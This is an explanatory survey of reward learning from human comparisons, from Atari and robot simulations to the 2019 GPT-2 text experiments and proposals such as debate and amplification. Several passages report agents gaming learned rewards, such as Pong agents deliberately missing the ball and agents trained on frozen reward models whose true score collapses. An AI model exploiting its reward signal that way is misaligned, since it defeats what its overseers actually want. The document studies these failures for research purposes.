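# Learning Rewards from Human Comparisons of Text

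## Background: reward learning and language models

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which human judgements of a system's behaviour supply the goal for its training. People mark which samples of the system's behaviour they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those preferences, and a second training process then adjusts the system to increase the predicted approval. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI explicitly stated, when it announced the chatbot, that it had trained the model this way.

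### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to every possible action in each state, and training adjusts these probabilities to increase the average total reward.

Lambert illustrates the terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The environment is the room, which warms and cools at a rate the thermostat cannot change. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, each a complete attempt at the task, the agent learns to turn the heater on when the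 room is cold and off when it is warm.

In reinforcement learning, someone traditionally had to write the reward by hand. This takes one line of code for a thermostat, but other tasks are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A programmer can always write a rough substitute, but training then tends to produce behaviour that scores well on the substitute without satisfying the person who wanted the egg. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can perform it, which rules out, for instance, controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. People can still recognise good behaviour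 in such cases, and reward learning uses that ability.

Writing poses the same difficulty. The usual programmable score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

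*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes that ROUGE captures surface similarity of wording, so it cannot establish whether a summary is factually right, and it penalises valid paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "the storm grounded the plane" and the score is the share of the reference that a candidate recovers. The candidate "the plane grounded the storm" is nonsense, but it contains all five of the reference's words and three of its four word pairs, so it scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on ROUGE-2. "Bad weather kept the aircraft down" is a good summary but scores 0.2 and 0. Using several reference summaries for each article reduces the penalty on paraphrase but does little to catch factual errors.

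A person could instead give the reward after every attempt, but training can require too many attempts for this to be practical. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged direct human reward at that scale "prohibitively expensive". Training on text can also take many attempts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained each text generator for 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one response. At half a minute per response, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to score a single run.

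Human labelers provided at most 60,000 labels, roughly one for every 33 episodes. Once the reward model has learned from these labels, it can score each of the 2 million responses using only some computing time, though it can be wrong about any of them.

### Language models as policies

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. GPT-2, the OpenAI model in the 2019 experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

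The probability of a whole response follows directly. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". If the three tokens of a very short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in their places, the response as a whole has probability 0.01. Such products shrink quickly, because the alternatives are so many. A summary in the 2019 experiments could run to 75 tokens, and there are more than 10³⁵⁰ different sequences of that length. Researchers therefore mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

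Pretraining sets the model's initial probabilities for the next token. It runs the network over a very large body of text (web pages, in GPT-2's case) and adjusts the network's parameters, which are its numerical weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The largest model that Ziegler and colleagues used has 774 million parameters.

A language model that has only been pretrained just continues text. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later and far larger model, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

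Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to direct such a model. It continues the same next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as articles with good summaries, so the model learns to imitate them. However, someone must write the good responses beforehand, and the training adjusts the model one token at a time. Reinforcement learning uses a score for the complete response and needs no example answer. As Lambert points out, it also teaches the model what to avoid, since responses with poor scores become less likely.

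A setting called the sampling temperature controls how varied the generated text is. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each token. The program divides each logit by the temperature T, exponentiates the results, and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. If there are two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens and usually give cleaner, less surprising text. Ziegler and colleagues built the temperature into the model they started training from, using 0.5 for news summaries and 0.7 for everything else.

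A language model is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and p(y | x) is the probability of taking that action. Lambert describes how this differs from more typical reinforcement learning problems. A thermostat's action affects the next temperature it measures, but a language model's response does not affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. The entire response receives a single reward, however many tokens it contains. A game-playing agent usually starts with random behaviour, whereas a language model can already write sentences, and careless training can destroy that ability.

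For that last reason, the method keeps two versions of the language model. The text generator is the version being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting version, used to measure how much the text generator has changed.

### Measuring drift: KL divergence

The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. To estimate it for text, one samples responses from the text generator, divides each response's probability under the generator by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm of the ratio and averages the results. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q,

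KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes i. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model assigns each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the text generator assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". "Yes" contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.53, to the divergence, and "no" contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about −0.16. The divergence is therefore about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten separate choices like this would add up to 3.7 nats, so longer responses can have larger totals.

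KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives 0.51 for the same numbers. When the text generator's distribution comes first, the divergence is small if the generator merely narrows its range of responses, but large if it often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. For example, a generator that always answered "yes" would have a divergence of only 0.69 nats from the even-handed reference model, although it would never give the other answer. If the reference model instead gave "yes" a probability of one in a thousand, a generator that answered "yes" nine times in ten would have a divergence of 5.9 nats.

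### The loop in four steps

With these parts in place, an experiment on text proceeds as follows.

1. **Sample responses.** The experimenters take prompts from a dataset and have the language model generate several responses to each. Ziegler and colleagues used four.
2. **Ask people.** A labeller, a person paid for the work, reads the prompt and picks the best response. One such judgement is a comparison. Showing four responses at once spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more material.
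3. **Fit the reward model.** The experimenters copy the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result to give the chosen responses higher numbers than the others. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores.
4. **Optimise the text generator.** A reinforcement learning algorithm, in the main early experiments Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the generator moves away from the reference model.

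The experimenters can stop there or return to the first step with samples from the changed generator. Christiano and colleagues had run the same kind of loop on video clips one to two seconds long, with sampling, human judgements and both kinds of training happening at the same time.

People give input only in the second step. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning on their answers, and the fourth step trains the generator on the reward model's scores for 2 million episodes. If the reward model gives high scores to something labellers dislike, nothing in the fourth step will reveal the error. The KL penalty limits how far the generator can change to exploit such an error, but it contains no information about what people want.

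### Four tasks for text

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied this loop, previously used in games and simulated robotics, to four natural language tasks. They acknowledged that other researchers had already trained translation and dialogue systems on human ratings. Their contribution was to combine human comparisons, a learned reward and reinforcement learning with a large pretrained language model. Lambert finds the paper strikingly close to later practice and credits it with formalising much of the field's vocabulary, including "reward models" and "KL distances".

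OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes all four tasks as text completion, which means producing the text Y that should follow some opening text X. Two of the tasks concern style and two concern summaries.

| Task | Prompt | Response | What labellers should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, from BookCorpus | Continuation of 24 tokens | The most positive and happy continuation |
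| Physical description | Book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, from BookCorpus | Continuation of 24 tokens | The most vividly descriptive continuation |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Post of up to 500 tokens, from the TL;DR dataset | Summary of up to 75 tokens | The best summary |
| Summaries of news | Article of up to 500 tokens, from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset | Summary of up to 75 tokens | The best summary |

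The TL;DR dataset is named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", which users of the discussion site Reddit use to introduce a short version of their own post. The research group Webis (2017) extracted about 4 million pairs of posts and summaries from 2006 to 2016. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with reference summaries. Both datasets can be used for supervised fine-tuning, and Ziegler and colleagues trained models on them this way for comparison. Their main reward-learning runs used the posts and articles as prompts but not the reference summaries, so everything those runs added to the pretrained model came from the labellers' choices.

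The style and summarization tasks also started from different models. For the two style tasks, the group first gave GPT-2 supervised fine-tuning on BookCorpus, so it could already continue a story in the style of a book before labellers judged any samples. For summarization, the group started from the pretrained GPT-2 without supervised fine-tuning and added "TL;DR:" after the post or article to prompt a summary.

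## Why reward learning was first tested in simulated environments

When Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to text in 2019, most of the evidence that it worked came from video games and simulated robots. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveyed five kinds of human guidance, including comparisons, and its examples of difficult tasks were also Atari games and simulated robot control. The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play games from an old home console. The robots are jointed figures in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

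### What a simulator provides

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for using Atari games. Every game has a well-specified score, so experimenters can hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to measure how well the agent plays. They can also use the score to answer comparison questions without a person, which makes experiments much faster.

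A synthetic judge, which robotics papers usually call a scripted teacher, is a program that answers comparisons from a known score. It adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the larger total, or reports a tie if they are equal. In Breakout, where the player breaks blocks with a bouncing ball, it would pick a clip in which two blocks break over a clip in which one does. The answers carry much less information than the score. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as rewards of 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn the size of a gap only from other comparisons, involving clips whose rewards fall in between.

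Attempts in a simulator also take little time. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million timesteps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 timesteps per second. One rented machine completed this in about a day. They could run each synthetic experiment three or five times and average the results, but they ran each experiment with human labels once.

Labellers only had to watch clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question. With very short clips, labellers spent much of their time working out what was going on. Above a certain length, answering time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose roughly the shortest clip in that range. In an Atari game, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 timesteps, about half a percent of the agent's experience.

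### Earlier work on preferences

Researchers had studied reinforcement learning from preferences for several years before they combined it with deep networks. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who in 2012 and 2014 had people compare whole attempts at a task. Akrour's group worked on small problems, and the continuous ones had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). The group also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-programmed features. This made learning much simpler, because the programmer had already decided what could affect the reward and only the weights were unknown.

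Aaron Wilson and colleagues had used comparisons of short clips in 2012, but they too relied on hand-coded features, and they generated synthetic feedback from the same statistical model that their method assumed. Other researchers used feedback from real people. In TAMER, a framework from 2009, a trainer watches the agent and marks its actions as good, neutral or bad, and the program learns to predict the marks. However, its tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn quickly. In some other systems, the agent learned only while the trainer was giving feedback, which would be impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to master.

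Christiano and colleagues worked with robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and with Atari games in which the reward model's only input was the screen. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but the clips were so short that this took less than ten times as much human time.

### The 2017 experiments

The group from OpenAI and DeepMind tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on labels from a synthetic judge and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm provided most of the human labels, but an author labeled two of the robotics tasks because time was short.

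On the robotics tasks, which ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged figure run, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because agents can receive a learned reward for behaviour that usually leads to a high score, which gives them useful signals sooner. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better.

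The Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved substantially but never caught up. Training on 5,500 human labels usually worked as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested several possible causes for the shortfall, including labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors on the same run, and the uneven rate at which labels came in.

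In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. An agent trained with human labels never learned to beat the first level. Synthetic labels on clips of the same length did eventually work, so the problem was probably the human judgements, and the researchers thought short clips of Qbert were confusing to watch. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent must overtake other cars, which rarely happens by chance. Labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained outperformed one that learned from the game's own score.

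The group then trained behaviours for which they had no reward function. A one-legged robot, Hopper, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The authors made these comparisons themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about outside labellers than the benchmark runs are.

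Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This method worked worse than picking pairs at random in some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues later dropped it.

The 2017 paper also estimates costs. A day of computing for an Atari agent cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, enough for some 5,000 comparisons, cost about $36. The group concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost a similar amount. This conclusion depends heavily on how quickly people can compare the clips, which at that rate is under four seconds per comparison. If each comparison took a minute, the same 5,000 would take 83 hours and cost about $600.

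### Tracing errors with a known score

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to the method. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the agent learned to imitate them before it began training on comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours, but a synthetic judge answered them in most runs. Even with about 1,000 comparisons, the agents did better than pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

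The study is most useful for its account of what went wrong with human labels. If an agent plays badly, the reward model may have fitted the labels poorly, or the agent may have failed to maximise the predicted reward. The labellers may also have made mistakes, or wanted something other than a high score. A known score helps the experimenter distinguish these causes. If synthetic labels work in the same game with the same networks, the fault probably lies in the human labels. The experimenter can then add errors to the synthetic labels at a chosen rate and measure how much mistakes alone would reduce the agent's performance.

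Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect in most games but noticeably hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The remaining problems came from preferences that looked sensible in a 1.7-second clip but didn't match the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors rated clips lower if the character died, although the score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by missing the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart.

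The hidden game score also revealed failures that the predicted reward would have concealed. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. They saw no lasting failure of this kind when they kept adding new labels during training. Christiano and colleagues had found a related problem in Pong when they collected all their labels at the start.

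### How the experimenters adjusted the simulators

A simulator can also make the method look better or worse than it is. The standard robotics tasks deduct points for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. People cannot see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the deduction. This was reasonable, but it meant the "true" reward in their comparison included only things a person could see.

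They also removed episode endings that depend on what the agent does. The simulation normally stops when a robot falls over, so if the predicted reward is mostly positive, a robot that stays up collects more of it and can learn to stand without any label about standing. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game. They blacked out the on-screen score, which a reward model could have learned to read, and covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

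Ibarz and colleagues kept most of these changes. In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface for air or the game ends. Without real endings, the extra time for shooting outweighed the small penalty for running out of air, so the agent never learned to surface. The expert's demonstrations averaged 74,374 points, while the agent with demonstrations and the full set of labels reached about 500. The missing endings only partly explain this gap. The comparisons also did not convey how much more a rescued diver was worth than a hit.

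The labellers' instructions also brought human judgement closer to the score. In Hopper, for example, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. For Ant they put standing upright first, and they credit this instruction for the advantage of human labels on that task. The benchmark runs therefore test whether comparisons can teach an agent a goal that the experimenters have already put into words. They are much weaker evidence about goals that people have not spelled out.

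### Synthetic judges in robotics today

Research on control and robotics still relies heavily on synthetic feedback. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models. Fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute the reliance on synthetic feedback to the cost and complexity of user studies.

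Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for selecting clips to compare, uses a scripted teacher "to evaluate the tasks quickly", although it also includes tests on a physical robot. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 500 to 1,000 synthetic pairs for each manipulation task. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on a real robot arm after training them in simulation on synthetic labels. Five volunteers also supplied 400 comparisons for one simulated task, but they saw each clip's cumulative reward as a rough guide, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

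Many of these papers add a small human test, with fairly encouraging results. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average performance was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people, though on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, call the shortage of human evaluation "alarming". Their main results also use simulated ratings, but they had eight people rate clips and found only a small loss of performance. *LEMUR* (2026) presents its human test as a proof of concept. The teachers were the paper's own authors, who each gave 200 answers in under half an hour.

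Some researchers try to make the synthetic judge more like a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that perfect answers are unrealistic, and built a benchmark with simulated teachers who are irrational in various ways. Even simple errors can greatly reduce performance. In a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues found that a standard method succeeded 16% of the time when the scripted teacher gave wrong answers in 10% of comparisons, and 2.3% of the time when the error rate was 15%. An agent with the true reward always succeeded. The contractors in the Atari study had erred in 5 to 10% of cases, so a benchmark with a perfect judge may hide a serious weakness. But simulated errors are the programmer's guess at how people go wrong. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models errors that depend on what happens in the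 clip, but leaves the question of how often people make them to future user studies.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested the substitution directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, using labels for each pair of clips from either a synthetic judge or a majority vote of 50 people. Labelling took place in ten rounds, the last after 190,000 training steps. The table gives average performance before and after the last round. A score of 1 would match an agent trained on the true reward.

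| Training steps | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic judge | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic judge | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels worked about equally well until the last round, when the synthetic labels worked better. Metcalf and colleagues think that people find it harder to guide the agent once both clips look close to the goal. The "walk" that people taught was a run, with both feet off the ground at once. On this evidence, a synthetic judge is reasonable for developing a method and for early comparisons between methods, but relying on one can lead researchers to considerably overestimate how good the final behaviour would be with human labellers.

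### What simulators leave out

Judging a Pong rally takes no reading and very little knowledge. The Atari contractors played each game for five minutes to prepare, and were told to consider only what they saw in the clip. A person comparing two summaries has to read the original first and then notice mistakes, such as a summary that says the wrong person resigned, and some mistakes are visible only to a reader who knows the subject.

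Most tasks where people would want to use reward learning have no true score. The backflip had none either, so Christiano and colleagues could only describe the behaviour and publish a video. That is enough for a backflip, which anyone can recognise, but it is less satisfactory for writing, because a fluent text can be wrong in ways that a quick look will miss. Researchers can build a synthetic judge for a narrow property of text such as sentiment, but they have no true score for whether a summary is good.

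A standard synthetic judge is also always consistent, whereas people disagree a lot, even about walking robots. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement between their participants using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.1 in the first round of labelling and 0.45 in the last. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people could choose how many grades to use, and they chose between 4 and 12. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

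Programmers can simulate a group of people with different tastes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) does this by giving each artificial user different weights on the same three features of a robot's movement and adding random errors. Every disagreement between these users therefore comes from different weights or random errors. Three features could not account for the ways people disagree about a summary, because they may have noticed different things in the article, or one may know that a sentence is false.

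## The case for natural language: practical use and safety

Moving reward learning to text had real drawbacks, because summaries take longer to judge than game clips and have no true score. Ziegler and colleagues still thought the move was necessary to make reinforcement learning useful outside simulators and to make it safe. They argued on practical grounds that many of the tasks people want done consist of text, that imitating human text does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own, and that programmed scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. They added, on safety grounds, that people express their values in language and that several proposals for supervising very difficult work need a system that can explain itself to people.

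### Tasks made of text

Much useful work consists of reading and writing, and the later use of reward learning in general assistants supports this premise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) listed real-world tasks that machine learning should help with, from ordering food and answering emails to software engineering and running a business. None of these tasks comes with a ready-made reward function. Conversation is an even clearer case, because the goal of a dialogue is hard to define without the person taking part in it.

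This alone doesn't show that such tasks need reinforcement learning, because a model could learn to answer emails by imitating many good answers. The case for reinforcement learning depends on what a model would not learn by imitation.

### Mistakes that imitation does not correct

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to continue text written by people, but when the model generates text, it has to continue its own output. If it gets a name wrong in the first sentence, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and it has not been trained to recover from the error.

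The risk grows with the length of the text. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being such a mistake, a continuation of 24 tokens has a 21% chance of containing at least one, and a summary of 75 tokens has a 53% chance. Ziegler and colleagues expected the problem to be worst in long dialogues. Reinforcement learning addresses it directly, because the model receives its score for text it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

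The results in Learning Rewards from Human Comparisons of Text partly support this premise. The paper evaluates summaries of 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The supervised model was accurate on 19 of the news articles and only 8 of the Reddit posts, so imitation had left many errors. But further training the supervised model on 60,000 human comparisons raised these counts only to 20 and 11. Models that skipped the supervised step were accurate much more often, mainly because they copied whole sentences from the source.

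A model can also learn from its own output through supervised training. In 2019, Braden Hancock and colleagues asked people what a dialogue system should have said, then trained it further on their answers. This works only if someone can write a better response. The premise is therefore a strong argument against training on a fixed collection of human text, but a weaker one against supervised methods that keep collecting corrections.

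### Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers had been applying reinforcement learning to text for several years before 2019, usually with a programmed score as the reward. They used ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translation. BLEU measures how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in human reference translations. Systems trained this way did well in published rankings because the rankings used the same scores.

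Leike and colleagues called BLEU a poor proxy for real performance and warned that directly optimising such measures leads to degenerate output. Romain Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser on ROUGE in 2017 and concluded that this "can be detrimental to the model quality". Ziegler and colleagues quote this remark in support of their own approach.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how well various automatic scores agreed with human judgements of summaries. They used an existing set of 500 news articles, each with a reference summary and four machine-written ones. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1, and the average served as the human judgement.

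They also trained reward models on these ratings and tested them on articles held out from training. The models read the article and the summary and need no reference summary. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranks summaries in the same order as people do. The last column gives the share of summaries picked out as good by each score that people also considered good. A summary counts as good to people if its average rating is at least 0.5 and it ranks in the top two for its article.

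| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of its "good" summaries that people also rated good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 41% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39% |
| BLEU (five versions) | 0.256 to 0.317 | 41 to 42% |
| Learned reward, no pretrained language model | 0.318 | 48% |
| Learned reward, built on BERT | 0.505 | 56% |

ROUGE is better than these figures suggest at its intended job of ranking whole summarisation systems, which it does fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each summary, and more than half of the individual summaries that ROUGE favours are not good.

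The large improvement required a pretrained language model as well as human ratings. A reward model without one scored 0.318, about the same as the best version of BLEU, while one that used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, scored 0.505. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' decision to build their reward models from GPT-2. Even the best learned reward had a linear correlation of only 0.531 with the ratings, which corresponds to 28% of their variation, compared with 9% for ROUGE-1. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since five raters give only a rough average.

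A better correlation is useful only if it leads to better summaries. Böhm and colleagues took an existing summariser, in which one network selects sentences and another rewrites them, and trained the selecting network on either ROUGE or the learned reward. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles, giving an average of 2.20 out of 3 for the learned reward and 1.75 for ROUGE. They rated the learned-reward summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE summary higher for 15%. The learned reward produced lower ROUGE scores, with a ROUGE-1 of 39.2 compared with 40.9 for ROUGE training. Six of the summaries from ROUGE training contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned reward.

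In a second test, five raters judged summaries of 30 articles. A summariser trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52, ahead of two published systems at 2.27 and 1.66. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. This comparison is weaker evidence for the reward itself, because the systems also differed in other ways, and the summariser trained on the learned reward was given a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

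Both samples are small, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the direction agrees with a larger test of style. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on human comparisons and another on the output of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Across 1,024 book excerpts, labellers preferred the first model's continuation 77% of the time. Of the three practical premises, the claim that programmed scores are weak has the best support.

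### Criteria that people put into words

The safety argument is that reward learning for language can represent important criteria that people care about during training. OpenAI gave "don't lie" as an example. A summary can contain a lie, but honesty has no obvious meaning for a simulated robot learning to hop.

In the 2019 experiments, the instructions told labellers to count a summary as bad if it included information that did not appear in the text or, for news articles, quotations that did not appear word for word. The reward model was trained only on which summaries people chose, not on these rules, so it could learn honesty only as far as labellers checked for it and based their choices on it. The rules also cover only faithfulness to the article, so a summary that accurately repeats an article's false claim passes.

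Leike and colleagues also suggested that people find it natural to give feedback in language, and could use it to describe a bad outcome before any system has caused one, so that a system could learn from the description much as people learn from stories. They thought that a system that already had concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback to learn what its users want. A language model pretrained on human writing is a plausible candidate for such a system, though in 2018 this was a conjecture. The 2019 method made little use of the other suggestions. Its labellers could respond only with a number from 0 to 3, even to a paragraph full of moral distinctions.

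### Supervising work that is too hard to judge

Reward learning assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for a yes-or-no question, because someone who does not know the answer cannot check a bare "yes". The assumption becomes reasonable if the system has to explain its answer. Three proposals from 2018 build on this idea, and Ziegler and colleagues cite all three as reasons to work on language.

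**Debate.** *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the person's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. The person has to settle only the point still in dispute. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

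*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes **amplification**, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round.

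Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which people use reward learning to train assistants for simpler tasks, and those assistants then help people judge a more capable system. If that system writes fantasy novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each new system can in turn help people judge the next.

None of these papers tested its proposal on people reading a model's explanations. In the debate experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the programs chose them. The amplification experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the person. The researchers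 acknowledged that this did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks into smaller ones. Leike and colleagues set out a research programme and left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

Amplification and debate don't always require language, so OpenAI slightly overstated the case when it called language "a necessary ingredient" for them. As Irving and colleagues point out, a novice can find out which of two Go players has the better position by letting them play on and counting the score. People need language when no rule settles the matter, for instance when a transit plan helps one district and harms another. Most of the tasks that motivate the proposals are like this, and Irving and colleagues named debate in natural language as their eventual goal. They began with images because dialogue systems were still too weak. The 2019 experiments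 partly filled that gap by training language models on people's judgements, although none of those models had to explain or defend an answer.

### Do explanations help people judge?

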